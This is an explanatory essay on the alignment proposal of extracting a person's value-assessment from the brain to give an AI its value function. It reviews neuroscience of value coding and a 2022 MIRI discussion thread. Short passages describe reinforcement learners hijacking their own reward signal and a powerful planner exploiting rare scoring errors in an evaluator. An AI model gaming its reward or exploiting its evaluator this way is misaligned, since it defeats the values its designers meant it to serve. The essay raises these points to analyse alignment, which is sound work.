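# Extracting human value-assessment from the brain: could it give an AI its value function?

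## What would it mean to extract a person's value-assessment?

Extracting value-assessment from the brain is a proposal in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people want. Value-assessment means the cognitive processes a person uses to judge real or imagined outcomes as better or worse. The proposal is to find those processes in a brain, work out what they compute, and run them on a computer, using their output to choose which outcomes an AI aims for. The idea is appealing because nobody has yet managed to write down what people want in a form that a powerful machine could safely follow, yet every human brain seems to contain some working version of it.

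Very few people have discussed the idea by name. One short statement of it appears in a comment thread, *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations*, which closed a series of debates published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. The thread invited questions for 2 March 2022. Karl von Wendt, a German novelist who writes science fiction as Karl Olsberg and blogs about AI risk, asked MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky whether he would destroy the world if he were superintelligent. If not, von Wendt reasoned, something in the way humans think must prevent it, and if people could understand what that is and transfer it to an AI, the AI should hold back too.

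The reply, which von Wendt took as Yudkowsky's own, was that he would "destroy the world" only from the perspective of natural selection, since he would remake it in ways that had nothing to do with spreading his DNA. He would give his fellow humans nice things, because evolution happened to leave him with that odd desire. Von Wendt then asked whether someone could copy such a goal function into a machine, since it exists in at least one brain and a network of neurons can therefore hold it.

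A commenter called AprilSR guessed that emulating a whole brain might work. Von Wendt had hoped to avoid that, so AprilSR suggested that perhaps people could get far enough with "legibility" to extract "the value-assessing part" of someone's brain and run it on a computer. A part of a brain or network is legible if one can tell what it computes well enough to isolate it and predict what it will do. AprilSR added that this did not look like a solution, though it might be a useful idea.

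Von Wendt said he had been thinking more of psychology, and pointed to two papers on conflicting goals that he found a bit shallow. Another commenter, ESRogs, said that nearly everyone already wants to encode human values in AI and that the difficulty is in the details. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, called the original question excellent and thought that how humans form their values was among the most neglected questions in the field. Nobody in the exchange worked out how to do the extraction, so the evidence for or against it has to come from research on its separate steps.

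Von Wendt's argument establishes that if one person would use great power kindly, then a physical system with acceptable values is possible. But no human has ever been superintelligent, and Yudkowsky's answer was a prediction about himself. These values have only ever guided a creature with a human's options. His description of them as weird and unpredictable favours extraction, because reading them off a brain looks less eccentric if nobody could derive them from a theory of evolution.

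### One wet evening in numbers

Much of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring it reward. *Neural Evidence and Behavioural Welfare Economics* (2025) treats both brains and artificial agents as systems that maintain value functions, decision rules and learning rules, which gives some reason to use the same terms for both. The terms are easy to confuse, but a small example distinguishes them.

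Ines is at home on a rainy Thursday. A friend across town cooks dinner most Thursdays and lets people drop in. Ines can go, or she can stay and eat leftovers. Suppose getting soaked is worth −2 to her, the friend's dinner +8, and the leftovers +3.

Those three numbers belong to her reward function, the rule that assigns immediate reward to events and so drives learning. Her world model is her internal representation of how things are and what would follow from an action. It contains the belief that the friend is in on three Thursdays out of four. (If the friend is out, Ines gets wet and eats nothing worth counting.)

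A value function combines the two. It is a learned estimate of the future reward to expect from a situation, and the usual definition is

$$V(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[R_1 + \gamma R_2 + \gamma^2 R_3 + \dots\right]$$

where $s$ is the situation, the $R$s are the rewards that follow it one after another, and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards. The expectation also depends on how the agent will behave from then on. With $\gamma = 1$, setting out is worth −2 + 0.75 × 8 = 4, which beats 3 for the sofa, so Ines should go. If she is impatient and $\gamma$ is 0.8, setting out is worth −2 + 0.8 × 6 = 2.8 and the leftovers win.

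The walk through the rain has the worst reward of the evening, but stepping out into it still has a higher value than staying dry. Sutton and Barto, in *Reinforcement Learning*, call value systems "hedonism with foresight". In one of their examples, a car too weak to drive straight up a hill receives a reward of −1 at every moment until it reaches the goal. The reward is the same everywhere on the slope, so it can't be used to tell good positions from bad ones. The learned value function can, because it amounts to an estimate of the time left to the goal. Value can also change while the rewards stay the same. If Ines finds the friend's door locked three weeks in a row, she'll expect less from setting out, even though she would enjoy the dinner as much as ever.

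A utility function gives every outcome a number so that a consistent agent prefers outcomes with higher numbers. For Ines, the outcomes are whole evenings. Getting wet but having dinner has a utility of 6, staying dry with leftovers has 3, and getting wet and going hungry has −2. Her expected utility from going is 0.75 × 6 + 0.25 × (−2), which is again 4.

The agreement ends if someone offers Ines a pill that produces the full +8 of the dinner while she sits at home. An agent that only maximises reward takes the pill, but an agent with a utility function over states of affairs values the evening spent alone with a pill, and that value may be 1. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* relies on this contrast when it sets aside current reinforcement learners, which might hijack their own reward function, and considers a future AI whose utility function encodes value for states of affairs.

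The planner, with its errors and biases, is the process that turns values and beliefs into behaviour. Ines may rate visiting the friend above staying home, believe that the friend is in, and still be on the sofa at nine because the next episode started automatically and she kept watching.

Extraction is supposed to produce an evaluator, a component that takes an outcome or a plan as input and returns a judgement of its value. An AI could then use it as its "value function", loosely meaning whatever it ranks outcomes with. The brain may not contain anything that corresponds to such a neat component. *Computational anatomy of human values* (2023) argues that human values are not utility functions and that humans do not maximise one. It describes values as the outputs of several interacting brain components, though it acknowledges that much of this account is speculative.

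*The Human's Hidden Utility Function (Maybe)* is more hopeful. It supposes that the brain has three conflicting valuation systems, and that people would on reflection reject the outputs of two of them. The remaining system might look enough like a utility function to use in coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's idea that an AI should act on what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. This proposal is tentative, but it is close to AprilSR's suggestion and adds a candidate for the part to extract.

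### Locate, read, connect

Some machines already have the structure that extraction needs. *Limits to legibility* explains that AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, has roughly two parts: a tree search, which looks ahead through possible moves, and a neural network, which among other things judges how promising a position is. Because the designers built these as separate parts, an engineer could take the network out and use it with a different search. The search is easier to follow because its reasoning is a sequence of board positions, while the network provides no such chain of steps. This is a difficulty for extraction, because the part to be extracted is the brain's counterpart of the network.

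In a brain, the first step is to locate the evaluator. For Ines, a researcher would have to separate whatever represents the worth of dinner (8) from whatever represents the chance of getting it (0.75), and both from the habits that keep her on the sofa, because all of these affect whether she stands up. If activity rises when Ines thinks about the dinner, it could reflect liking, expectation, or preparation to move.

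The next step is to read the evaluator. A recording that decodes as "8" when Ines imagines the dinner captures one output, but the extractor needs the rule that produces the outputs, including for dinners she hasn't imagined. The evaluator's inputs are patterns of neural activity that represent the friend's kitchen, the smell, and the company, and someone has to know that code well enough to write new inputs in it.

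Then the evaluator has to be connected to a machine that plans. The machine brings its own world model, lists the plans open to it, predicts the outcomes of each, and asks the evaluator for scores. In symbols, it chooses

$$a^* = \arg\max_a \sum_o P(o \mid a)\, E(o)$$

where $a$ is a plan, $o$ an outcome, $P$ the machine's own probabilities and $E$ the extracted evaluator. Suppose the machine has learned that the friend is probably travelling, and puts the chance of dinner at 0.1. Using Ines's own scores, it gets −2 + 0.1 × 8 = −1.2 for going and tells her to stay in.

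The main attraction of taking the evaluator alone is that the machine keeps her values but replaces her beliefs with better ones and doesn't copy her sofa habit. However, the machine must translate its predictions into the form that the evaluator takes as input. If it makes an error there, $E$ will be a correct judgement of the wrong outcome.

According to *EA's brain-over-body bias*, most alignment work instead aims at the preferences that people state or reveal through their choices. A system that learns from behaviour sees that Ines stayed home, and must guess whether she likes leftovers, thought her friend was out, or never got round to leaving. A system that learns from ratings asks her to score a sample of evenings and fits a model to the scores. Both methods produce an approximation from the outside, and how it behaves far from the sampled cases depends on the learning method as much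 as on Ines. AprilSR brought up extraction after dismissing reinforcement learning on similar grounds, calling it a known strategy that probably wouldn't produce the right properties. The hope behind extraction is that the mechanism that generates Ines's ratings would generalize to new cases as she does.

Two related proposals would avoid part of this work. Whole-brain emulation would simulate a particular brain on a computer in enough detail to reproduce its behaviour. The simulation would copy the evaluator along with everything else, so nobody would have to find it. Training on brain signals would use recordings as additional data for a model, without extracting the evaluator itself. *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) proposes this for brain regions involved in valuation.

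### What a working evaluator would have to do

An evaluator that could only score everyday outcomes like dinners would be of little use, because a capable AI will also consider outcomes that no one has lived through, such as a town where nobody needs to work or a medicine that stops ageing at thirty. The evaluator must judge these sensibly from descriptions, which leave most things out. If Ines were told about the medicine, she would want to know who gets it and what happens to the birth rate, and her verdict would depend on the answers. Either the evaluator must understand enough to raise such questions, or the AI must guess in advance what she would have asked.

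It must also judge as the person would. An obvious test for humans is to hold back some cases, ask Ines about them, and compare the answers. A later exchange in the *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations* thread shows how much it helps to be able to ask. One participant wanted researchers to prove their methods on simpler creatures before trusting them with people, starting with planarian flatworms or even "gliders", small patterns that move across the grid in the Game of Life. Someone replied with a mock solution, an AI that earns a point whenever the glider moves forward, but conceded that the programmer had chosen this value, whereas humans can supply the rewards themselves. Another reply supported the idea of a trial on the roundworm *C. elegans*, with a universe full of well-fed worms as the sign of success, but acknowledged that any such result would depend on somebody's interpretation of what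 a worm values.

People can say what they value, but they don't always give the same answer. *Distinctions when discussing utility functions* separates a utility function that represents someone's initial intuitions from one that represents their impressions after a lot of deliberation. Ines may recoil from the medicine on Monday and favour it by Friday. An evaluator that matches her Monday judgement is accurate for that day but may still be the wrong one to build on, so whoever runs the test has to decide beforehand which judgement counts. They also have to look at which comparisons the evaluator gets wrong, as well as how many. An evaluator that matches Ines's judgement in 99 comparisons out of 100 is excellent if the exception is a choice of soup, but useless if it is whether people should go on existing.

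The evaluator also has to keep judging well when an AI searches for high scores. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, granted the general point elsewhere in the thread, while arguing about forecasts. He agreed that searching or optimising over many estimates leads to systematic errors. Suppose the evaluator wrongly scores one plan in ten thousand far above any good plan. Ines, comparing ten options, has about a 0.1% chance of encountering such a plan. A planner that scores a million plans will encounter about a hundred, and because it picks the highest-scoring plan, it will almost certainly choose one of them.

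Comparing the evaluator with Ines on a few hundred ordinary cases would probably not reveal the fault. Such an evaluator could still help her choose between ten flats, but a powerful planner could not safely maximise its scores, which is its intended role in the proposal.

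## Does the brain have a separate part that assesses outcomes?

Extracting the brain's value-assessment requires first finding the part that does it, which assumes that such a part exists. Neuroscientists have searched for one for about thirty years, mostly to learn how people and animals choose. Many believe they have found it in two neighbouring areas of the frontal lobes. The orbitofrontal cortex lies just above the eye sockets, and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex lies beside it, towards the middle of the head. Researchers draw the border between them in different places, and some treat the two as one region. Other neuroscientists doubt that the brain usually calculates value at all.

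### Dopamine and surprise

The best-understood signal related to value comes from dopamine neurons, cells in the midbrain that release the chemical dopamine widely across the brain. In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague proposed that brief changes in the firing of these cells match the reward prediction error, a quantity that many reinforcement learning programs compute in order to learn:

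$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$$

Here $s$ is the situation an animal has just left, $s'$ is the one it has entered, and $r$ is the reward it received in moving between them. $V$ and $\gamma$ are the value function and the discount from Ines's evening. The error $\delta$ is positive when things go better than expected and negative when they go worse, and the learner corrects $V(s)$ by adding a fraction of $\delta$ to it.

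Suppose a monkey sees a light and a moment later gets a squirt of juice worth 1. Let $\gamma$ be 1, and suppose the monkey adds half of each error to its estimate. At first the monkey hasn't learned that the light predicts juice, so $V(\text{light})$ is 0 and the juice produces an error of 1 + 0 − 0 = 1, which raises $V(\text{light})$ to 0.5. On the second trial the juice produces an error of 0.5. The light also produces an error of 0.5, because it takes the monkey from a situation worth 0 (it can't tell when the next light will come) to one worth 0.5. After many trials $V(\text{light})$ is close to 1. The light then produces an error of about 0 + 1 − 0 = 1, and the juice produces an error of about 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. If the experimenter withholds the juice, the error is about 0 + 0 − 1 = −1.

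Dopamine neurons behave much like this. In the experiments that *Neural Evidence and Behavioural Welfare Economics* describes, an unexpected reward set off a burst of firing. Once the animal had learned that a cue predicted the reward, the neurons fired in a burst at the cue, and their firing didn't change when the reward arrived. When an expected reward failed to arrive, firing dropped below its usual level.

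The formula matches the dopamine signal well, but copying that signal would not produce an evaluator, because the signal tracks changes in expectations. Suppose Ines is halfway to her friend's house for dinner. The dinner is worth 8 to her and she gives it a 0.75 chance of happening, so her situation is worth 6. If the friend texts that the food is ready, $\delta$ is 8 − 6 = 2, and if the friend texts to cancel, it is −6. When she sits down to eat, having known for ten minutes that she would, $\delta$ is 8 − 8 = 0, even though eating the dinner is what she values most.

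Still, if dopamine neurons carry $\delta$, something in the brain must supply the $r$ and $V$ in the formula. Part of $r$ presumably comes from innate circuits that respond to things such as sugar and pain. For $V$, a common model of the circuit has a "critic", which learns how good situations are, and an "actor", which learns what to do in them. *Neural Evidence and Behavioural Welfare Economics* points out that the critic learns from the rewards a person collects through her actual behaviour. If Ines often turns back at the first puddle, her critic will give setting out a lower value. A copy of her $V$ would therefore reflect some of the planner's faults, which extraction was supposed to exclude.

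The brain may also have more than one reward signal $r$. Reinforcement learning programs usually work with a single reward, but *Reinforcement Learning and its Connections with Neuroscience and Psychology* (Subramanian, Chitlangia and Baths, 2020) describes a songbird experiment that suggests brains use several. Strobe flashes taught the birds to avoid a place without changing how they sang, while bursts of noise changed how they sang without teaching them to avoid a place. The birds seem to have had separate measures of "bad" for different kinds of learning, so reading only one of them would not reveal a bird's overall assessment of noise.

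### Cells that track the worth of juice

A study of monkeys choosing drinks provides evidence for a more general evaluator. Padoa-Schioppa and Assad (2006), in *Neurons in Orbitofrontal Cortex Encode Economic Value*, offered monkeys two juices in varying amounts and inferred the juices' relative value from the monkeys' choices. If a monkey is indifferent between one drop of grape juice and three drops of apple, a drop of grape is worth three drops of apple to it. The experimenters can then look for cells whose activity follows this value.

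They recorded from 931 cells in the orbitofrontal cortex. The activity of 505 of them (54%) varied with the type of offer, while fewer than 5% varied with where the offers appeared on the screen or which way the monkey moved. So the cells were probably not just preparing an eye movement. Later work sorted them into three groups, described in *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice* (2020). The activity of the first group varies with the value of one of the juices on offer. The second group's activity varies with the value of whichever juice the monkey chooses, so in the example these cells would respond equally to one drop of grape and three of apple. The third group's activity depends on which juice the monkey chose. These variables are roughly the inputs and outputs of a decision, and defenders of value coding think the three groups are parts of a circuit that makes it.

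Changing an animal's hunger is another way to check whether a cell responds to value. *Theory Change in Cognitive Neurobiology* (2025), an overview of rival theories of the orbitofrontal cortex, cites experiments in which monkeys' cells responded to an odour paired with a juice. The response fell after the monkeys had drunk their fill of that juice. The odour was the same, but the juice was now worth less to them. A cell that only identified the odour should have kept responding as before, although a full monkey may also pay less attention, which could weaken the response.

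Correlations like these don't show whether the activity influences choice. Defenders therefore rely on experiments with electrical stimulation. According to *Neuronal origins of reduced accuracy and biases in economic choices under sequential offers* (2022), these experiments causally link the offer values in the orbitofrontal cortex to what animals choose. If changing the activity changes the choice, the cells are at least part of the mechanism that produces it. This is better evidence than any recording, but the stimulated animals were choosing between familiar drinks, so it doesn't show that the same cells would assess a medicine that stops ageing.

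### One scale for money, music and food

An evaluator for people's purposes would have to compare goods as different as dinners, money and company. Neuroeconomists, who study the neural basis of choice, call a single scale for all goods a common currency. In *The valuation system*, Bartra, McGuire and Kable (2013) looked for one in the human brain by pooling 206 studies with 3,857 participants. All the studies used functional MRI, which measures blood oxygen as a rough sign of neural activity. The participants considered or received things they liked to different degrees, including money, drinks, music and pictures of faces. The researchers then looked for places in the brain where the reported effects clustered more densely than chance would explain.

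An effect counted as positive if activity rose with value. Of the 200 studies that reported any positive effects, 112 reported them in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex. Only 12 of the 77 studies that reported negative effects found them there. The region responded about as often to money (46 of 82 studies) as to rewards that people could enjoy immediately, such as drinks and music (17 of 33). It responded in 22 of the 27 studies that examined when people made a decision and 72 of the 140 that examined when they received something. The responses during decisions fit an evaluator, which has to judge outcomes before they happen.

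Bartra and colleagues next looked for brain areas that passed five tests: more positive than negative effects, positive effects when people made a decision, positive effects when they received the outcome, positive effects for money, and positive effects for immediate rewards. Only two small clusters passed all five. One was in the striatum, a group of structures deep in the brain that receives much of the dopamine. The other was in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex and measured 3.6 cubic centimetres, less than a teaspoonful.

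If a separate part of the brain assesses outcomes, this region is the best candidate. But the method can't show that the same cells handle money and music, because it counted any effect within a centimetre, and cells with quite different functions could lie that close together. *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice* (2023), a review that disputes the idea of a common currency, cites more direct evidence of a shared scale. In one experiment, activity towards the back of the region followed the rate at which people exchanged money for looking at attractive faces.

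There is also much less evidence about bad outcomes than about good ones. Some areas, such as the anterior insula, respond to both large gains and large losses, so they probably register how important an event is. A study that offers only rewards can't distinguish such an area from one that evaluates outcomes. Studies of losses could, but only 10 studies reported any positive effects among penalties, and these did not cluster anywhere in the brain. Bartra and colleagues acknowledge that activity in their "valuation system" might rise with gains and be flat for losses. They also left out physical pain, which has its own literature. An AI that got its evaluator from a region with a flat response to losses would have no reason to prefer a small loss to a large one.

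*Economic value in the Brain* (Newton-Fenner, Hewitt and colleagues, 2023) raises a different concern, that pooling such varied tasks may distort the resulting brain map. Its analysis includes only studies in which people bid for goods under rules that make it best to bid exactly what the item is worth to them. This gives a cleaner measure of value but limits the analysis to things with a price.

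### People with damage to the region

If a brain region assesses outcomes, damage to it should impair that ability. The classic case is EVR, a patient whom Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio described in 1985. Surgery to remove a tumour had damaged the lower and middle parts of both his frontal lobes. He still scored well above average on intelligence tests, but he lost jobs, went bankrupt, and could take hours to decide where to eat. He would compare the menus, seating and atmosphere of several restaurants and still not settle on one.

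*Economic and social values in the brain* (2023), a review of such cases, lists apathy, poor judgement and indecisiveness among the usual effects of ventromedial damage. In 2011 Nathalie Camille and colleagues measured the problem more exactly by having people choose between bundles of goods and looking for contradictions, such as preferring a first bundle to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first. Someone whose choices never form such a cycle behaves as if maximising some utility function. People with ventromedial damage contradicted themselves more often than others did.

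Damage to this region also changes moral judgement. In 2007, Michael Koenigs and colleagues reported on six patients with damage to it on both sides of the brain. The patients approved more often than other people of doing something horrible to one person to save several others, such as smothering a baby whose crying would give away a hiding place. Their answers to less upsetting moral questions were normal.

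This shows that normal choice and some normal moral judgements depend on the region, but not that the region computes value. EVR may have had trouble choosing restaurants because he had no sense of how good each one was, but he might equally have been unable to compare them or to stop collecting information. Brain damage can also cut fibres that pass through the damaged area and connect other areas, in which case the symptoms come partly from disrupting areas that look intact on a scan.

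Koenigs's patients could still say which acts were right, and mostly agreed with everyone else. Camille's patients contradicted themselves more than usual, but they didn't choose at random. Other parts of their brains must still have been able to judge outcomes. An evaluator taken from a healthy person's ventromedial cortex would lack those parts, so its moral judgements might differ from the donor's as much as the patients' differed from healthy people's, though in a different way.

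Experiments on animals have given conflicting results, even though they should be easier to interpret because the researcher decides which cells to switch off. *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice* (2018) reports a negative result. Zhou, Gardner and Schoenbaum (2021), in *Is the core function of orbitofrontal cortex to signal values or make predictions?*, note that animals can do without the orbitofrontal cortex in simple tasks where they have already experienced what each option is worth. They describe an alternative theory, in which the region represents how a task is structured and the animal uses this to predict many things, including value. If that is right, the region thought to assess outcomes is largely part of the brain's world model. Extracting it would copy the donor's beliefs about what leads to what, but the AI was supposed to use better beliefs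 of its own.

Defenders can reply that the inactivation study silenced only the medial orbitofrontal cortex, whereas the value cells in monkeys are in a more central part. In *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices*, Ballesta, Shi and Padoa-Schioppa (2022) still give the region a direct role in choosing. Both sides may be partly right, since an animal could use the region for unfamiliar or difficult choices and rely on habit for the rest. That would be fairly good for extraction, because an AI's hard cases are unfamiliar ones. But *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making* (2023) reports that disturbing the medial prefrontal cortex, part of the striatum, or part of the thalamus also changes how animals decide. All of these areas contain signals of subjective value, so if there is an evaluator, it probably has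 several parts.

### Choosing without calculating value

Hayden and Niv (2021), in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, doubt that people and animals usually choose by computing the value of each option, as most of this research assumes. By value they mean a single number for a thing's worth, on a scale that covers every kind of good and does not depend on what else is available. They accept that the brain may compute such a number when it has to. Economists mostly claimed only that people behave *as if* they maximised utility, just as Milton Friedman's billiards player makes shots as if he understood the geometry. Neuroeconomists then looked for an actual calculation of utility in the brain.

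Someone can choose without using any such number. For example, they could take the larger of two flats if the rents are within €75 of each other, and the cheaper one otherwise.

| Flat | Rent | Size |
|---|---|---|
| A | €900 | 60 m² |
| B | €950 | 70 m² |
| C | €1,000 | 80 m² |

Someone following the rule prefers B to A and C to B, because in each pair the rents are close and the preferred flat is larger. But they prefer A to C, because A is €100 cheaper. No set of values could reproduce these choices, since B would have to be worth more than A, C more than B, and A more than C. Psychologists have found that shortcuts like this predict much of human choice, including circular choices. An AI that picks the outcome with the highest score needs a score for every outcome. If a person's judgements come from rules like this one, the brain contains no such scores to extract, and somebody would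 have to invent them.

Hayden and Niv also mention an older idea from psychology, that people construct their preferences when asked for them. This would explain why different ways of asking produce different answers. Copying human value-assessment would then mean copying the whole procedure, including its sensitivity to how the question is asked.

In the experiment that first reported value cells, the cells responded weakly to an option B when the alternative was a better option A, and strongly to the same B when the alternative was a worse option C. That looks like a record of which option the monkey preferred, which would come after the comparison, whereas an evaluator has to supply the values being compared. Padoa-Schioppa and Assad (2007) replied in *The representation of economic value in the orbitofrontal cortex is invariant for changes of menu* by reporting cells whose responses to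 a juice typically stayed the same when the other juice changed. Hayden and Niv mention this result but say that most studies found the responses to depend on the alternatives. Some of that dependence may be harmless, because a cell has a limited range of firing rates and may have to adjust how it maps them to the values on offer. But a person reading the cell would then need to know that mapping to interpret its firing rate.

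Another possibility is that the cells identify the options without valuing them. If an experiment uses only three juices, a cell that happens to fire most for the best juice and least for the worst will look like a value cell, even if it only helps to tell them apart. Hayden and Niv propose presenting two offers of 0.05 ml of juice together, in a combination the animal has never seen, and checking whether the cells respond as they do to a single offer of 0.10 ml. They should if they encode amounts of value, but there is no reason to expect it if they encode only identities. As far as Hayden and Niv knew, nobody had tried this. The test seems fair, and a positive result matters more for extraction than for economics, because an extracted evaluator must handle combinations that the person it came from never encountered.

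They also offer a different account of what the brain learns. In the actor-critic model, the actor stores only tendencies to act. If four actions bring 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice, the actor may end up with strengths of 0, 0, 1 and 0. The actor behaves perfectly, but nobody could tell from these numbers that the fourth action is as good as the third, or that the second is better than the first.

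An experiment by Stefano Palminteri and colleagues (2015), which Hayden and Niv cite, suggests that people learn somewhat like this. Participants learned which of two options won more often, and which of two others lost less often. When they later had to choose between the worse winning option and the better losing one, they tended to choose the losing one, apparently because it had been the better of its pair. A chance of winning is worth more than a chance of losing, so an evaluator that copied this learning would rank the two options in the wrong order.

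Even so, the actor-critic model leaves more to extract than Hayden and Niv's title suggests. They point out that neither the actor nor the critic holds the values of individual actions. But the critic does hold the values of situations, and the aim of extraction is to obtain a judgement of outcomes. The critic's estimates still depend on the donor's habits, so they aren't quite what people usually mean by their values.

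Finally, researchers normally infer how much someone values a thing from how readily she chooses it, which may not be a reliable measure. Experimenters can change what people choose just by training them to attend to one item more than another, which shouldn't alter what the item is worth, and activity in the orbitofrontal cortex changes along with the choices. So the cells might follow preference, whatever its source. To show that they follow value, researchers would need cases where preference and value differ, and an independent way of knowing the value in those cases. Hayden and Niv think this problem can't be solved even in theory. That may be too pessimistic, since researchers can also ask people what they would endorse on reflection, but then those answers set the standard for "value", and the brain data have to be checked against them.

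### Wanting and liking

Preferring something is also different from enjoying it. Kent Berridge, a neuroscientist at the University of Michigan, distinguishes "wanting", the motivation to pursue a reward, from "liking", the pleasure of receiving it. He and Terry Robinson destroyed nearly all the dopamine in the relevant parts of rats' brains. The rats stopped seeking food and would have starved if nobody had fed them. But when the experimenters put sugar solution in the rats' mouths, the rats licked their lips just as healthy rats do, so they apparently still liked sugar even though they had stopped wanting it.

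The opposite happens in addiction, where people may crave a drug more and more while enjoying it the same amount or less. Ines has a milder form of this problem if each new episode keeps her on the sofa but she doesn't much enjoy any of them. Hayden and Niv concede in a footnote that value inferred from choices reflects only wanting. Much of the evidence for value cells rests on choices, so an evaluator built from those cells might give the next episode a high score even if Ines wouldn't much enjoy it.

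Extracting liking instead would not be enough, because liking is a response to something happening now, and Ines also cares about events that she will never experience, such as how her friend gets on after she moves abroad. She may judge such an outcome to be good while feeling little pleasure and no craving. Neither wanting nor liking, as Berridge distinguishes them, is quite the value-assessment that extraction requires, though both contribute to it.

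### Value signals all over the brain

Some apparent value cells may be statistical accidents. Lotem Elber-Dorozko and Yonatan Loewenstein argued in 2018 that this could explain many reports of cells in the striatum that encode how good each action is. In the usual experiment, an animal gradually learns which action is more rewarding, so the value of that action drifts upwards over many trials. A cell's firing also drifts, perhaps because the animal is getting tired. Two drifting quantities will often appear to be related even if they aren't, and standard tests miss this because they treat every trial as independent. When Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein applied those tests to recordings from unrelated experiments, the tests wrongly detected action values there too. With a stricter method, they could no longer detect action values in recordings from the striatum.

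The objection is weaker against the juice experiments, because the offers there change from trial to trial. Value therefore jumps up and down, and a slow drift in firing can't produce the same pattern. But the objection is a reason to be cautious about the long lists of brain areas that supposedly contain value signals, which are part of the argument that value is everywhere in the brain.

Even neurons that do encode value seldom encode only value. Many neurons in the prefrontal cortex respond to several things at once, such as the value of an offer, its position and the rule of the task. Neuroscientists call this mixed selectivity, and Hayden and Niv report that it seems to be normal in the prefrontal cortex, including the regions that other researchers associate with value.

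Suppose one cell fires at a rate of 10 + *v* + *p*, where *v* is the value of a juice and *p* is 2 if the juice is on the left and −2 if it is on the right. A juice worth 3 on the left and a juice worth 7 on the right both give a rate of 15, so this cell's rate alone cannot distinguish them. Suppose a second cell fires at 10 + *v* − *p*. The two cells then fire at 15 and 11 for the first juice, and at 15 and 19 for the second. Adding the two rates, subtracting 20 and halving the result gives 3 for the first juice and 7 for the second.

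So researchers can still read value from cells with mixed selectivity if they record enough of them and know how to combine them, but extracting value as a separate part is harder. Taking out the two cells wouldn't produce an evaluator free of position, because each cell carries both value and position. In a real brain the mixture would contain many more variables, probably including some that nobody has thought to look for.

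The largest survey so far of how such signals spread through a brain is *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* (Angelaki, Benson and colleagues, September 2025), by the International Brain Laboratory consortium. The consortium recorded from 139 mice in 12 laboratories, using 699 insertions of fine probes that reached 279 brain areas. It detected 621,733 units, many of which combine the signals of several neurons. Strict checks left 75,708 well-separated neurons.

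Each mouse saw a pattern on the left or right of a screen and had to turn a wheel to bring it to the centre. It got a drop of water for a correct turn, or a burst of noise and a two-second wait for a mistake. After training, the mice were right 81% of the time. Every laboratory used the same task and analysis, so brain areas could be compared fairly, which had rarely been possible before.

When Angelaki and colleagues held the other variables constant, only 0.5% of neurons responded differently depending on which side the pattern was on. About 4% responded differently depending on which way the mouse was about to turn, and these choice signals appeared in more regions, including parts of the hindbrain, midbrain, thalamus and cortex. Many neurons across essentially the whole brain responded to reward. The consortium's announcement, *Complete brain activity map revealed for the first time*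 (2025), presents the results as a challenge to the idea that the brain processes information in a strict hierarchy.

This means we can't find the evaluator for extraction just by looking for activity that changes when a reward arrives, because that would select most of the brain. But widespread activity doesn't imply that every area assesses outcomes. A mouse that gets water also licks, swallows and becomes more alert, and each of these affects activity in many areas. A reward signal could also start in a few places and spread, as dopamine does. The mice never had to weigh one kind of good against another, so a small circuit for doing that could exist without appearing in this experiment. There is also far more room for such a circuit in 3.6 cubic centimetres of human cortex than in a mouse's brain.

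The theory of value coding has therefore survived, although the part of the brain it describes is less separate than an extractor would like. Even the theory's defenders don't know where the brain first computes the offer values that appear in the orbitofrontal cortex, and nobody else does either. *Neuronal activity in the gustatory cortex during economic choice* (2024) acknowledges this gap, and reports that activity in the taste area of monkeys' brains reflected the flavour, quantity and subjective value of the juice the animal chose. The monkey may work out what a drink is worth there, in the orbitofrontal cortex, or somewhere in between. If human brains are similar, the cells that register Ines's dinner as 8 could lie well downstream of where the brain applies the rule that an extractor needs.

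## Should one copy the innate reward circuits or the values a person has learned?

The cells that register dinner as 8 reflect something Ines has learned. She wasn't born liking her friend's cooking, so some other part of her brain must have supplied the rewards that taught her to like it. If someone asked what she valued most, she probably wouldn't mention dinner. Anyone who wants to extract her values therefore has to choose among three targets: the innate circuits that produce reward, the value function she has learned from those rewards, and the values she endorses in words after thinking about them.

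Suppose Ines sees a stranger who has fallen off his bicycle and broken his wrist. She winces before she has time to think, perhaps because an innate circuit responds to cries of pain. She has also learned to care about strangers in trouble, so one line of news about a flood abroad can upset her even though she hears no cries. And she believes that people should prevent suffering when they can do so with little sacrifice, so she gives €10 a month to a relief charity, even in months when she feels nothing about floods.

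In reinforcement learning notation, the wince belongs with the reward $r$ and the learned concern with the value function $V$. Her belief about preventing suffering doesn't appear in the formula. The three usually agree, but an AI given only one of them would behave differently from an AI given another.

### The small part that doesn't learn from scratch

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, thinks the innate circuits are the ones to study and adapt. In *Two subsystems: Learning & Steering*, which he last revised in January 2026, he divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. The learning subsystem starts with random connections, produces useless output at first, and improves with experience. It includes the cortex, hippocampus, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum, and makes up more than 90% of the brain by volume. The steering subsystem is the rest,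 basically the hypothalamus and brainstem. Genes specify most of what it does, which includes sending rewards to the learning subsystem.

This resembles the discredited theory that evolution added a rational brain on top of a reptilian one. Byrnes rejects that history because the earliest vertebrates already had forerunners of both subsystems. He keeps only the division of labour between them.

He uses mice to explain why the division exists. A dark shape spreading across the upper part of a mouse's view is often a bird, so it helps if mice run from such shapes without having to learn to. But genes can't connect the right neurons in the visual cortex to running, because each mouse's cortex learns its own patterns and the genome doesn't fix which neurons will represent a spreading dark shape. Mice also have a second visual system in the brainstem, where the detector for these shapes is always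 in the same place, so genes can connect it to running.

Alex Turner makes a similar argument about human values. Genes can't attach a reward to the idea of a stranger in a flood, because they can't specify which of Ines's neurons will represent that idea. She must therefore have learned her concern about floods, with a cruder innate signal guiding the learning.

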